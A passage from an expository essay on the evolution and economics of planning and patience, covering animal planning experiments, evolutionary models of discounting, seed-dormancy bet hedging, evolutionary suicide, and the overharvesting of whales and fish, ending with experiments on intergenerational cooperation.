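In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) came closer to setting a problem that crows cannot solve using learned value. The team, which included researchers who had disagreed about earlier studies, preregistered the experiment. They taught crows to use a stick to get food from a tube, a stone to release food from a platform, and a hook to operate a food dispenser.

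In each trial that followed, a crow saw one baited apparatus for a minute and then moved to another compartment. Five minutes later it could choose one of five objects: the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or a small piece of apple. After another ten minutes it could return to the apparatus with its chosen tool.

The crows first learned this sequence with the tube alone. When the tube contained meat, which they like, the best choice was the stick. When the tube contained apple and the five objects included meat, the best choice was to take the meat at once. Four of the six crows that began this stage learned to choose correctly.

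In the test, the apparatus alternated between the platform and the dispenser, so the crow needed the stone on one trial and the hook on the next. The stick had brought the most food during the training with the tube, but it was the wrong choice on every test trial. The four crows chose correctly on 9, 7, 7 and 3 of their 10 trials. Choosing at random among the five objects would give an average of 2 correct choices.

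A crow that always took the object with the highest learned value would have kept choosing the stick. Lind's model, as he used it for the apes and ravens, could not pass this test either, because the crow saw the same five objects on every trial. The successful crows must have used their memory of which apparatus they had just seen.

But the crows might have chosen the right tool without expecting to return to the apparatus ten minutes later. Before the test they had learned which tool worked with each apparatus, so remembering the platform might have been enough to make the stone attractive. The crows also got food for correct choices during the test, although Boeckle and colleagues found no sign that the crows improved. The researchers accept that they cannot completely rule out some form of learning from association, but consider it unlikely.

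They propose a further test in which the crow sees someone remove or destroy the apparatus before it chooses. A crow that expects to use the stone later should then take the apple, while a crow that merely associates the stone with the platform should still take the stone.

Because there were only four crows, lucky guessing is also harder to rule out. A crow that had learned to ignore everything but the stone and the hook, and then guessed between those two, would get at least 7 out of 10 right about one time in six. Together the four crows got 26 out of 40, and they would do at least that well by such guessing about one time in 25. Davies and Clayton consider the evidence for planning in animals highly controversial, but think the strongest evidence comes from studies of the crow family, including this one.

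#### Evidence from the brain

Brain recordings from rats offer evidence about planning that does not depend on interpreting the animals' choices. Some cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, are each active when a rat is in a particular place. Davies and Clayton describe experiments in which a rat paused before setting off for a remembered goal, and these cells became active in the order of the places along a path to it. The sequence predicted where the rat went next, even when the route was new.

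In another experiment, rats received a mild shock in one part of a track. When they later approached that part, the activity of the cells traced the path from where the rats stood to where they had been shocked, and the rats turned away. This looks much more like working out consequences than Lind's model does, though the cells may also be strengthening memories. The routes covered only a track or a small area.

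### Preparing tools and journeys in the wild

In the Republic of Congo, chimpanzees catch termites with thin plant stems that they fray at the end to make a brush. To reach underground nests, they also need a strong stick to open a tunnel. Musgrave, Koni and colleagues used camera recordings to find out where the chimpanzees got their tools (*Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, 2023).

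The chimpanzees brought 190 of 239 fishing stems to the nests, but only 8 of 42 digging sticks. They usually picked up a digging stick that was already at the nest. This makes sense, because the sticks last for weeks or months while the stems soon wear out. The chimpanzees never brought digging sticks to nests above ground, where they do not need to dig. On seven occasions they arrived at an underground nest with both tools.

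The chimpanzees probably did not carry tools around in case they found a nest. They appear to have had a particular kind of nest in mind, but the cameras covered only a small area, so Musgrave and colleagues often could not tell whether a chimpanzee had seen the nest before collecting its tools. The researchers also classify the behaviour as planning for a current need, such as hunger, so it does not refute the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. Learned value could also explain the behaviour, since an adult has brought stems to nests and eaten termites many times.

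Thom and Clayton raise similar doubts about a study that followed five female chimpanzees for 275 days. The females set out for breakfast earlier when other animals were likely to compete for the fruit. They more often slept on the way to breakfast when it was figs, which do not last long on the tree. But these were adults who had known the forest for years, and they may already have wanted food when they chose where to sleep. Thom and Clayton ask what a chimpanzee would do if something delayed it in the morning. If it changed course to a tree where fruit was more likely to remain, habit would be a poor explanation.

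In these field studies, the longest interval between forming an apparent plan and carrying it out was in orangutans in Sumatra. Large adult males give loud calls that carry for over a kilometre, and they face one way throughout each call. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* (van Schaik, Damerius and Isler, 2013) used data on 1,169 calls by 15 males to compare the direction of the calls with the direction the male travelled afterwards. If the two directions were unrelated, they would differ by 90 degrees on average.

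After a male's first spontaneous call of the day, the typical difference was 45 degrees an hour later and 62 degrees six hours later. Calls males gave in the evening, shortly before building their nests, also predicted where they went the next day. The difference was about 50 degrees at both eight in the morning and four in the afternoon, although there were only 24 cases by the afternoon.

An orangutan has to find branches that will hold its weight, so it cannot keep to a straight line by accident. A male that still travels roughly in the direction he called the evening before has probably kept that direction or a destination in mind overnight. It is unclear from the calls how he chose it. He might have compared several areas and chosen the best, or headed for a place where he had often found fruit or females.

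### Preparing for a winter the animal has never seen

None of the plans in these studies extends much beyond a day, and the crows had to plan only ten minutes ahead. Peter McCluskey observes in *When Will AIs Develop Long-Term Planning?* (2023), on his blog Bayesian Investor, that few species seem to do anything that requires planning more than a few days ahead. The main examples of months-long preparation he could find were beavers building dams and squirrels storing food. Both behaviours seemed to him so specialised that they probably depend on instincts the animals cannot adapt to new tasks.

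The evidence on squirrels supports him. Literary Hub's *Instinct vs. Insight* points out that even a young squirrel that has never experienced a winter will collect and store food. It cannot be remembering an earlier shortage. Like the custom of keeping seed, the behaviour could have spread without any squirrel foreseeing the cold, provided only that squirrels varied genetically and winter reliably followed autumn.

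How far ahead an animal prepares is therefore a poor measure of its planning ability. A squirrel prepares months ahead and a crow only minutes ahead, but the crow's behaviour is better evidence of planning because it changes with the problem. The seed-yield test uses the same criterion to distinguish planners from those who follow a custom.

McCluskey also infers that general long-term planning is hard to evolve. It took a very long time to appear, even though the success of humans suggests that it is valuable and that natural selection probably favoured it to some extent. Long-term planning may also be rare because most animals gain little from it. Van Schaik and colleagues point out that innate rules and simple learning are often nearly as good, and that a larger brain uses a lot of energy. A squirrel that already stores enough food by instinct would benefit little from being able to imagine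 the winter.

These explanations are compatible, and comparing living species does not show how much each contributes. Under either explanation, skill at one kind of long preparation does not carry over to other kinds.

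## What natural selection favours over one generation and over many

Natural selection led squirrels to store food, and it may also have shaped human patience. It can produce traits that help a lineage (an ancestor and its descendants) survive rare disasters, and traits that help each animal outdo its neighbours but ruin the whole population.

### Why a daughter's benefit might count for half

The anthropologist Alan Rogers tried to derive human patience from genetics in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994). He assumed that selection had reached an equilibrium in which no mutation that changed people's patience could still spread. People should then be indifferent between two options that pass on their genes equally well.

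A gene might lead a mother to give up some food now so that a relative has more later. Giving up the food slightly lowers her own chance of survival, and the later food raises the relative's. Rogers multiplies each change in survival by the person's reproductive value, which is her expected contribution to the future population given her age and condition. Reproductive value is highest around the start of adulthood, because a young girl may die before she has children and a woman of 50 will probably have no more.

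The relative's gain needs two more adjustments. She carries the gene only with probability r, her relatedness to the mother, which is 1/2 for a child and 1/4 for a grandchild. And if the population grows at a yearly rate ρ (the Greek letter rho), a birth t years later makes up a smaller share of a larger population. The gene neither spreads nor dies out when

relative's gain / mother's loss = e^(ρt) × v(mother) / (r × v(relative))

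Here v is reproductive value, and e^(ρt) is the factor by which the population has grown in the meantime.

Suppose a mother of 29 saves something for her newborn daughter, who benefits from it at 29. Their reproductive values at that age are equal, so they cancel. In a stable population ρ is zero, which leaves 1/r, or 2. The daughter must gain twice what the mother gives up, so a delay of one generation halves the weight of the benefit. Hanson's suggestion that each child gets half as much attention rests on the same fraction.

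For a generation of T years, the yearly discount rate is

(ln 2)/T + ρ

Rogers used a generation time T of 28.9 years, from the population of Taiwan in 1906. With no population growth, this gives a discount rate of 2.4 per cent a year, or a discount factor γ of about 0.976 and an effective span of about 42 years. He noted that long-term interest rates after inflation are also around 2 per cent.

People should be less patient than this at some ages. A young woman's reproductive value is about to fall, so food that keeps her alive now does more for her genes than the same food later. Rogers used birth records from nineteenth-century Utah to calculate that a 20-year-old woman should discount the next five years at 5.9 per cent a year but the years from 35 to 40 at only 0.7 per cent. A benefit at 40 would be worth a little over half as much to her as the same benefit at 20. For delays of more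 than 50 years, the rate settled at about 2 per cent at every age.

Rogers found some support for the age pattern in high crime rates among young adults and in studies where college students discounted quickly and people near retirement did not. But students also have less money than people near retirement, and that alone can make them look impatient, as it did with the hungry household.

### Why the 2 per cent figure fails

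In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection: Comment* (2008), the economists Arthur Robson and Balázs Szentes accepted Rogers's approach but rejected his figure. They objected first to how he measured reproductive value. Following the geneticist Ronald Fisher, Rogers counted expected future births, adjusted for population growth. That works if all newborns have the same prospects. But if parents pass on resources, a child who inherits more is more likely to survive and have children, so its birth should count for more.

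Their counterexample is a species that lives for up to three years and breeds at the end of each year. Only two-year-olds have any resources, so only their offspring inherit anything. The offspring of three-year-olds inherit nothing and more of them die young, but Fisher's measure gives them the same value as the offspring of two-year-olds. It therefore overstates what a parent gains by surviving to age three, and predicts that two-year-olds will save less for their young than selection favours.

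Their second objection concerns the transfer from a mother to a daughter of the same age. Rogers used it to calculate an interest rate, which makes sense only if mothers make such transfers up to the point where giving a little more would no longer be worthwhile. Robson and Szentes showed that there may be no such point. In their example everyone has the same resources at a given age, so an extra unit of food is worth as much to the daughter at that age as to the mother. Saving is then worthwhile only if R, the factor by which savings grow, exceeds 2G, where G is the growth factor of the population. If R is smaller, mothers should make no transfers of this kind. The interest rate in the example depends on other transfers, which offspring consume when they are younger than their parents were.

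A single interest rate also cannot suit every mother. Saving for a newborn daughter is worthwhile only if the savings double by the time she reaches her mother's present age. This requires a rate of about 3.5 per cent a year if the mother is 20, but only about 2.3 per cent if she is 30. At Rogers's rate of 2.4 per cent, the 20-year-old should therefore save nothing for her daughter's twentieth birthday, while the 30-year-old gains by saving for her daughter's thirtieth.

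Rogers himself warned that a given transfer might not take place, and his estimates by age allow for uncertainty about who will benefit. But the objection about unequal newborns applies to those estimates too. Robson and Szentes credit him with the surviving idea that selection favours parents who act as if they were adding up the reproductive values of everyone their choice affects. A child's relatedness of one half still makes parents favour the present, but it does not set a single discount rate for every population.

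### Growth, mortality and shared danger

Selection can also act on patience through parents' choices about when to have children. Suppose each member of one lineage leaves two descendants at age 20, and each member of another leaves two at age 40. After 120 years the first lineage has 64 descendants for each founder and the second has 8. To keep up, each member of the slower lineage would need to leave four descendants at 40. A person with a γ of 1 would value two births now and two births in 20 years equally, and her genes would become rarer.

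Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, worked out how strongly selection should favour early births. If individuals' risks of death are independent of one another, the discount rate equals the population's growth rate plus its mortality rate. A parent who delays a birth by a year may die first, and if she survives, the same birth is a smaller share of a larger population. With 2 per cent mortality and 1 per cent growth, a birth next year is worth 0.98/1.01, or 97 per cent of a birth now.

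This rate seems too low for humans. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that yearly mortality during human evolution ranged from 1 per cent for ten-year-olds to 4 per cent for sixty-year-olds, with a long-run growth rate near zero. Measured discount rates are as high as 12 to 20 per cent a year.

They suggest that shared dangers such as epidemics and famines explain the difference. A disaster that strikes all ages equally slows population growth but does not change the choice between an early and a late birth, because it threatens the child already born as much as the parent who waited. Selection therefore still favours the higher discount rate that suits a growing population, even if repeated disasters keep long-run growth at zero.

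A numerical example suggests that the effect is small. Suppose a population grows by 2 per cent and loses 2 per cent of its members to death in an ordinary year, and that a disaster kills half of it about every 35 years. Long-run growth is then close to zero and average mortality is about 3.4 per cent, which together imply a discount rate of 3.4 per cent. Selection instead favours 4 per cent, the sum of growth and mortality in an ordinary year. For shared danger to produce a rate of 12 per cent, the population would have to grow by 10 per cent in ordinary years, doubling every seven years, which is faster than humans can reproduce. Shared danger can therefore explain why the rate is higher than long-run growth plus average mortality, but not why it is several times higher. The measured rates also come from people's economic choices, which reflect debts and doubts about payment as well as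 patience.

When disasters affect some ages more than others, the discount rate that natural selection favours can change over a lifetime. Under conditions that Robson and Samuelson consider plausible, it falls with age. But neither their model nor Rogers's explains why people abandon their plans, such as by joining a gym and then refusing to go. In both models the rate depends on a person's age and not on how soon the reward is due, so a plan that looks worthwhile in January still looks worthwhile in February. Robson and Samuelson describe a model by Dasgupta and Maskin in which people can change their minds because a future reward may vanish or arrive early, but they object that it assumes selection ultimately favours maximising total consumption, instead of deriving what selection favours from population growth.

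Margo Wilson and Martin Daly found that women in Chicago neighbourhoods with higher mortality tend to have children earlier. This is consistent with danger making people less willing to wait, but differences in poverty and schooling between neighbourhoods could also explain it.

Impatience is therefore not a defect in itself. In a growing population, a lineage that waits without getting more in return falls behind, so its members' patience would not make them more competent if the goal were to leave descendants. But most people have other goals, and an inherited discount rate that once helped their ancestors' genes to spread does not help someone who wants a comfortable old age.

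### Surviving bad years without foreseeing them

Shared danger also affects which lineages survive. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and two types of plant multiply by different factors in each kind of year.

| Type | Good year | Bad year | Average growth factor | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The long-run growth rate is the geometric mean of the yearly factors, which here is the square root of the good-year factor times the bad-year factor. For A this is √0.8, or about 0.89. A good year and a bad year, in either order, leave 80 plants for every 100 at the start. If half of the next 20 years are good, 1,000 plants of type A will shrink to 107, while 1,000 of type B will grow to about 2,600. If this continues, A dies out and B persists.

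A still has the higher average, about 38,000 plants after 20 years, because a few lucky histories produce enormous populations, though most do not. With 15 good years out of 20, for example, 1,000 plants would become more than 335,000.

An observer's verdict on the two types depends on the evaluation horizon.

| Years observed | Chance that A has grown more than B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 17% |
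| 20 | 13% |
| 100 | 2% |

A would be the better type if each plant had its own good and bad years. About half the plants would then do well every year, and the population would grow by about 20 per cent annually. A's population actually shrinks because a drought hits all the plants at once.

Biologists define bet hedging as a strategy that makes reproductive success less variable but lowers its average (*Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments*, 2020). The best-studied example in plants is seed dormancy. In the 1960s, theorists predicted that plants in unpredictable climates would benefit if some of their seeds stayed dormant in the soil even when conditions were right for growth (reviewed in *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development*, 2024).

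Suppose a seed that germinates produces four seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and 90 per cent of dormant seeds survive each year. Good and bad years are again equally likely.

| Share of seeds that germinate | Good year | Bad year | Average growth factor | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.45 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| 35% | 1.99 | 0.59 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
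| 10% | 1.21 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

If every seed germinates, the first bad year wipes out the lineage. If only a tenth do, too few plants grow in good years to prevent a slow decline. The best share to germinate is about 35 per cent. As with the squirrels' stores, selection could favour this share without any plant predicting the weather.

#### What happens in real seed banks

Desert plants show part of the expected pattern. Researchers on Tumamoc Hill in Arizona have followed annual plants, which live for one season and survive between seasons as seeds. The Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks* summarises 21 years of their data. Species whose reproduction varied more from year to year, mainly because they were more sensitive to rainfall, germinated a smaller share of their seeds. The laboratory concludes that delayed germination works as bet hedging.

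The comparison covers only ten species, and dormancy could be a cause of the variation in plants' success between years instead of a response to it. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection leads to evolution towards wider population size fluctuation* (2023) suggests that a large store of dormant seeds may have come first. Because the store protects a species from bad years, mutations that make its growing plants do very well in some years and badly in others could then spread.

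Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues (2022) carried out a more demanding test in *Bet hedging is not sufficient to explain intraspecific variation in germination patterns*. They monitored 20 populations of a Californian wildflower, *Clarkia xantiana*, for 15 years and ran germination experiments for three. Delayed germination raised long-run population growth in only 7 of the 20 populations. The optimal germination rate in their model was two to five times the observed rate. Populations facing greater risks did not delay germination more. Bet hedging may still contribute to dormancy in this species, but something else must explain why so many seeds wait. Their model leaves out crowding, so if seedlings compete for space, a seed that waits for a less crowded year may do better than the model predicts.

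#### Growth is not the same as survival

The long-run growth rate does not fully determine which population lasts longest. In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) simulated populations of 100 individuals for 100 generations. In one set of simulations, they kept the long-run growth factor at 0.95, so that all the populations would eventually die out, and made growth more variable. More populations survived the 100 generations when growth varied more. A population of 100 that shrinks steadily by 5 per cent a generation falls below one individual by the end, whereas one with variable growth may by chance have enough good generations to survive.

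In another simulation, parents divided their offspring between two habitats. In one, numbers grew by 20 per cent in two years out of three and fell by 30 per cent in the third. In the other, they fell by 2 per cent every year. Long-run growth was highest when about 85 per cent of the offspring went to the riskier habitat, so placing some in the other habitat increased growth even though a population could not survive there on its own. The split that gave the best chance of survival depended on how many generations Okabe and colleagues counted. The number of generations hardly affects the comparison of types A and B over a century, because A shrinks quickly and B never does. It matters more for small populations that are declining under every strategy.

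### When selection drives a population extinct

Most species that have ever lived are extinct. Biologists usually blame changes in the environment, but *Evolutionary suicide* (2005), a review of mathematical models, discusses another possibility. In evolutionary suicide, a population that could have survived adapts in a way that makes it unable to survive.

Natural selection favours individuals that do better than others in the same population, so a trait can spread while making everyone worse off. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, explain that the interests of individuals and the population can differ when the value of a trait depends on how common it is. Each individual changes the environment they all share, as in a tragedy of the commons such as overfishing.

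#### A model of microbes that stop contributing

A model of soil microbes shows how this happens. The microbes release enzymes that break dead plant matter down into dissolved food. Making enzymes uses up resources, but the food is available to every microbe nearby. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation reveals how microbial adaptation influences soil decomposition* (2020) calculates the growth rate of a rare mutant in a single large, well-mixed population. In simplified notation it is

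(1 − s) × F − m

where s is the share of its resources that the mutant puts into enzymes, F is the growth it could get from the available food if it made none, and m is its death rate. A single mutant has almost no effect on F, which depends on what all the other microbes release. It can therefore always grow faster by lowering s.

If the other microbes put 30 per cent into enzymes and their numbers are steady, their growth just balances their deaths, so 0.7F = m. A mutant that puts in 20 per cent grows at 0.8F, which is 14 per cent more than it needs to replace itself. Its descendants take over, and then a mutant that puts in 10 per cent has a similar advantage over them. Each cut benefits the microbe that makes it but reduces the food supply, until the population makes too little enzyme to support itself and dies out.

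Looking further ahead would not help a microbe, because one that foresaw the collapse and kept making enzymes would feed its competitors and leave fewer descendants. It is in the same position as a household on the common field.

The outcome depends on the population being large and well mixed. In smaller populations, chance matters more, so mutants that contribute less may fail to spread, and microbes that contribute more sometimes take over.

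In some models, the strategy that selection favours in the short term is harmful in the long term. *ESS for life-history traits of cooperating consumers facing cheating mutants* (2010) considers consumers that divide each season between feeding and reproduction. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is one that no rare mutant can beat. The paper reports, without giving the proof, that the stable strategy within a season always drives the consumers extinct over many seasons. A cooperative strategy can allow consumers and their food to coexist, but it does not last because mutants that depart from it do better each season.

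Extinction can also be sudden. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* (2019) describes a common pattern in which a population evolves past a tipping point. The population can then no longer maintain itself at a healthy size, and a small further change in a trait is enough to cause a collapse. In another version, a predator evolves a broader diet, a competing species can then move in, and the predator dies out.

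#### Competition between males

Natural selection can favour moderate effort when overwork would leave an animal with fewer descendants of its own. A kestrel that works too hard to feed one brood, for example, shortens its own life, so it may raise fewer young in total.

*Parallels and promising directions in the study of genetic, cultural, and moral evolution* (2018) recounts the evolutionary biologist Hanna Kokko's argument that selection for male reproductive success can produce traits that harm females, and that intense competition between males can bring a whole population closer to extinction. A male that gains an extra mating takes it from a rival, so the competition adds no offspring to the total, but a male always gains by outdoing his rivals a little more. Kokko regards this as selection favouring short-sighted behaviour. The term fits the result, but the males need not be short-sighted,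 since a male that foresaw the population's decline would still lose matings by holding back.

#### How strong is the evidence?

Evolutionary suicide appears in many kinds of model, but *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that few researchers have looked for it in real populations. To demonstrate it, they would have to show that a trait spread and that this trait, rather than disease or climate change, caused the extinction. Species that vanished long ago rarely leave evidence of both.

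Laboratory populations are easier to follow. *Parallels and promising directions in the study of genetic, cultural, and moral evolution* describes soil microbes that changed the acidity of their surroundings fast enough to drive themselves extinct. This shows that organisms can destroy the conditions they need, but it is weaker evidence for evolutionary suicide, which also requires selection to spread the harmful trait through the population before the collapse.

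Comparisons between species provide indirect evidence. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a 2017 review, lists traits that selection may favour in individuals although they raise a species' risk of extinction: large body size in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals. A higher risk does not make extinction certain, and a large mammal species may die out because of a new predator or hunters that would have wiped it out regardless of its size. The models establish that selection can destroy a population, but how often it has done so in nature is unknown.

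### Can a species be competent?

Paternotte (2020) observes in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* that biologists often treat either nature or individual organisms as agents that maximise something. The analogy often works for individuals. For example, a soil microbe that makes less enzyme behaves as if it were trying to outgrow its neighbours, although it has no aims.

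Describing a species as if it pursued a goal works much less well than describing an individual that way. *The Meaning of Death*, a review of why some single-celled parasites kill themselves, explains that selection adapts groups only in exceptional circumstances, because competition between individuals usually destroys the benefits of cooperation. Each parasite acts as if it were maximising its own growth, but the population as a whole does not act as if it were pursuing any goal.

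Long survival can be luck, so it does not by itself show that a species is competent. After 20 years, A is ahead of B in 13 per cent of histories, and in those histories an observer might judge A the more competent plant even though it is very likely to die out. Survival is better evidence of competence if the species has lasted through many bad years, or if several separate populations with the same trait have all survived.

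It would be more useful to define competence as a species' ability to survive particular dangers, including ones it has not yet met. That ability depends on the species' traits, and an observer can often estimate it in advance. If 35 per cent of the seeds in the earlier example germinate each year, about a fifth of the store is left after three bad years in a row, and it can recover. After thirty bad years, only about one seed in ten million is left. The plant is therefore well prepared for ordinary droughts but not for a change of climate. Its dormancy could even harm it if a new beetle arrived that ate seeds in the soil.

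## Why people use up resources their descendants will need

People have hunted whales almost to extinction, emptied fishing grounds and cleared ancient forests. Such losses are probably the most common evidence that humans are short-sighted. People often know that a resource is running out and keep using it, unlike the microbes in models of evolutionary suicide, which destroy their food supply without foreseeing anything. People may do this because they care little about the future, misjudge how much use the resource can sustain, or expect others to take whatever they leave.

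### An owner who plans perfectly

Suppose one person owns all the whales in a sea, knows exactly how they breed and can plan as far ahead as she likes. Catching a whale costs her nothing, and the price never changes. Each year a population of N whales grows by

rN(1 − N/K)

In logistic growth, r is the growth rate when whales are few, and K is the capacity, the largest population the sea can feed. If r is 5 per cent and K is 100,000, growth is fastest at 50,000 whales, which add 1,250 a year. The owner could catch that many every year for ever.

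She may do better by selling some of the 50,000 and investing the money. Her discount rate, δ, is the yearly return that makes waiting worthwhile for her, and it corresponds to a discount factor γ of 1/(1+δ). The table gives her yearly income in whales if she reduces the population and earns δ on the proceeds.

| Whales kept | Yearly catch | Income if δ is 3% | Income if δ is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
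| 50,000 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 20,000 | 800 | 1,700 | 2,600 |
| 10,000 | 450 | 1,650 | 2,850 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,500 | 3,000 |

She should keep selling as long as one more whale in the sea would add less than δ to yearly growth. That extra growth is r(1 − 2N/K), and setting it equal to δ gives the best population:

N = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)

If the owner of a whale population has a discount rate of zero, she keeps the population at half its carrying capacity. At 3 per cent she keeps it at 20 per cent of capacity. At 6 per cent she kills all the whales, because even the last few breed too slowly to match the return on her other investments.

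The two rates correspond to a γ of about 0.97 and 0.94, or effective spans of about 34 and 18 years. Both rates are within the range economists usually assume. The owner who exterminates the whales has foreseen everything and made no error in her plan. She need not be selfish, because she could leave the money to her grandchildren. They would be worse off only if they wanted something from living whales that the money could not buy, and her calculation leaves out that possibility.

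Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, showed in *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species* and *The Economics of Overexploitation*, both published in 1973, that even a private owner who maximised profit could wipe out a valuable species that breeds slowly, as whales do. This can happen only if the discount rate is high enough compared with the species' growth rate and the last animals are still worth catching. Before then, economists had mostly blamed overfishing on the lack of an owner.

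#### When whales become expensive to catch

The last whales are often not worth catching, because rare animals take longer to find. Suppose the cost of catching a whale doubles whenever the population halves, and that hunting only breaks even at some share b of capacity. The share n that the owner should keep then solves

2n² − (1 + b − δ/r)n − bδ/r = 0

The table compares the results for costless hunting with those for a break-even point of 10 per cent of capacity. The growth rate is again 5 per cent.

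| Discount rate | Share kept if hunting is costless | Share kept if hunting breaks even at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 55% |
| 3% | 20% | 34% |
| 6% | 0% | 22% |
| 20% | 0% | 13% |

The cost of hunting can keep whales from being wiped out even when the discount rate is above their growth rate. This protection is weaker if catching the last whale would still be profitable. Clark found that a discount rate above twice the growth rate is then enough to cause extinction.

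The more impatient the owner, the closer the population gets to the break-even point, where hunting stops being profitable. A hunt open to everyone also reduces the population to that point, because new hunters keep joining as long as they can make a profit. A population at 10 per cent of capacity could therefore result from either one owner who cares nothing for the future or a hundred patient hunters who compete with one another.

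Hunters can also drive a species extinct without catching the last animal. Many species need a minimum number of individuals to survive, for example so that they can find mates. Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, concluded that extinction depends on whether this minimum is above the smallest population worth hunting. If whales need 15 per cent of the population their habitat can support, and hunting stays profitable until only 10 per cent is left, they will die out. If hunting stops being profitable at 20 per cent, they can recover. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, showed that if a species with such a minimum starts out with a small enough population, extinction is the most profitable choice for a sole owner at any discount rate.

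### Two patient fishers

Few wild animals have a single owner. *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions* (Taylor and Weder, 2023) examines two cases, sharks and the North American buffalo, each hunted by many people at the same time.

Suppose two fishers share a lake. Each season, each can catch 10 tonnes of young fish or leave them to grow. Ten tonnes left to grow become 15 by the next season, and the two fishers share them equally.

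A fisher who leaves her 10 tonnes of young fish gets back 7.5 tonnes next season, worth 7.5γ today. That is less than 10 even if γ is 1, so she does better to catch them now, whatever the other fisher does this season. If both leave their fish, each gets back 15 tonnes next season, which is worth more than catching 10 now whenever γ is above 2/3. With a γ of 0.9, each loses the equivalent of 3.5 tonnes every season that they don't cooperate. Like the households around the common field, they may both know this and still catch the young fish.

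Repeated play can change the result. Suppose each fisher leaves her young fish as long as the other has always done so, and that after any cheating both catch everything from then on. Keeping to this deal for ever is worth

(15γ − 10)/(1 − γ)

A fisher who cheats benefits once from the fish the other has left, which is worth 7.5γ, and gets nothing from the deal afterwards.

| γ | Value of keeping the deal | Value of cheating | What happens |
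|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2.5 | 4.5 | Even a sole owner would catch the fish |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 5.25 | A sole owner would leave the fish, but two fishers would not |
| 0.9 | 35 | 6.75 | Two fishers can keep the deal |

The deal can hold if γ is above about 0.76. Adding fishers raises this threshold only slightly, to 0.81 for ten fishers and to no more than 0.82 however many there are.

Whether the fishers can see what the others catch matters much more. If two fishers each have a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, but either could cheat for seven seasons before the other noticed, both would gain by cheating. Even if all cheating is visible at once, they may never start limiting their catch. A fisher who expects the other to catch everything gains nothing by leaving fish in the lake, because her rival will take them. Patience makes cooperation possible, but the fishers still have to agree to cooperate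 and trust each other.

Talking to one another seems to help people manage shared resources. In 2010 Janssen and colleagues reported that groups earned more from a shared resource when their members could communicate. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* and found a benefit about half as large.

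### Future people cannot keep a bargain

The fishers' deal depends on each being able to punish the other. People who will need a lake in a hundred years can't punish someone for fishing it out today, or reward them for sparing it. Hauser, Rand and colleagues studied this problem in *Cooperating with the future* (2014) with an experiment they called the Intergenerational Goods Game.

A group of five people, called a generation, receives a pool of 100 units. Each person can take up to 20 units, which she keeps as money. If the group takes 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refills for another group of five. If it takes more, all later groups get nothing. The game has an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each generation, so it lasts five generations on average.

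The players, Americans recruited online, received 50 cents for taking part and could earn up to a dollar more. A fair share was 10 units, so leaving enough for the next group cost a player about 50 cents. She got nothing in return, however long the game lasted, so even a perfectly patient player would take all 20 units if she cared only about herself.

Hauser and colleagues started 20 games in which players chose freely how much to take. Although 68 per cent of the players took 10 units or fewer, only 4 of the 18 games that reached a second generation still had a full pool. By the third generation only two games had a full pool, and no group in the fourth generation received anything.

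Poor foresight does not explain this result, because the analysis included only players who had passed a test on the rules. Most of them were also willing to give up money for strangers. But if four people take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is lost.

#### Binding votes

In another 20 games, each player proposed an amount and everyone in the group received the median, the middle of the five proposals. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

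Voting helps partly because it limits what a selfish minority can do. If each member of a five-person group has an independent 68 per cent chance of showing restraint, all five will do so about 15 per cent of the time, but at least three will do so about 81 per cent of the time. Voting also reassures people who will hold back only if others do. With voting, the share of players who chose 10 units or fewer rose to 88 per cent.

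The vote has to bind everyone, because many more pools failed when three players voted and the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, only 1.5 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84 per cent under a full one. A full vote also depends on voters' concern for others, because a selfish majority would vote to take everything.

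Camerer and colleagues replicated the main result. They repeated the comparison between free choice and voting with 22 groups and found an effect 1.02 times as large as the original. This was one of 13 results they confirmed out of the 21 experiments they repeated. However, they tested only the first generation, and the stakes were again small.

In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) tested whether voting still works when people do not know how much they can take from a shared pool without exhausting it. The limit was 40 units. Some groups knew this, while others knew only that it was between 30 and 50. Without voting, 17 per cent of groups preserved the pool when they knew the limit and 23 per cent when they knew only the range. With voting, 88 and 85 per cent did.

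Balmford and colleagues also simulated applying the median rule to the choices of people who had not voted. This separates the effect of overruling selfish players from how voting changes people's choices.

| Simulation | Pools preserved, limit known | Pools preserved, limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No voting | 19% | 8% |
| Same choices, with the median rule applied afterwards | 33% | 56% |
| Actual voting | 90% | 78% |

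When people knew the limit, most of the improvement came from them changing their choices, but overruling the extreme choices accounted for more of it when they did not know the limit.

#### One decider or three

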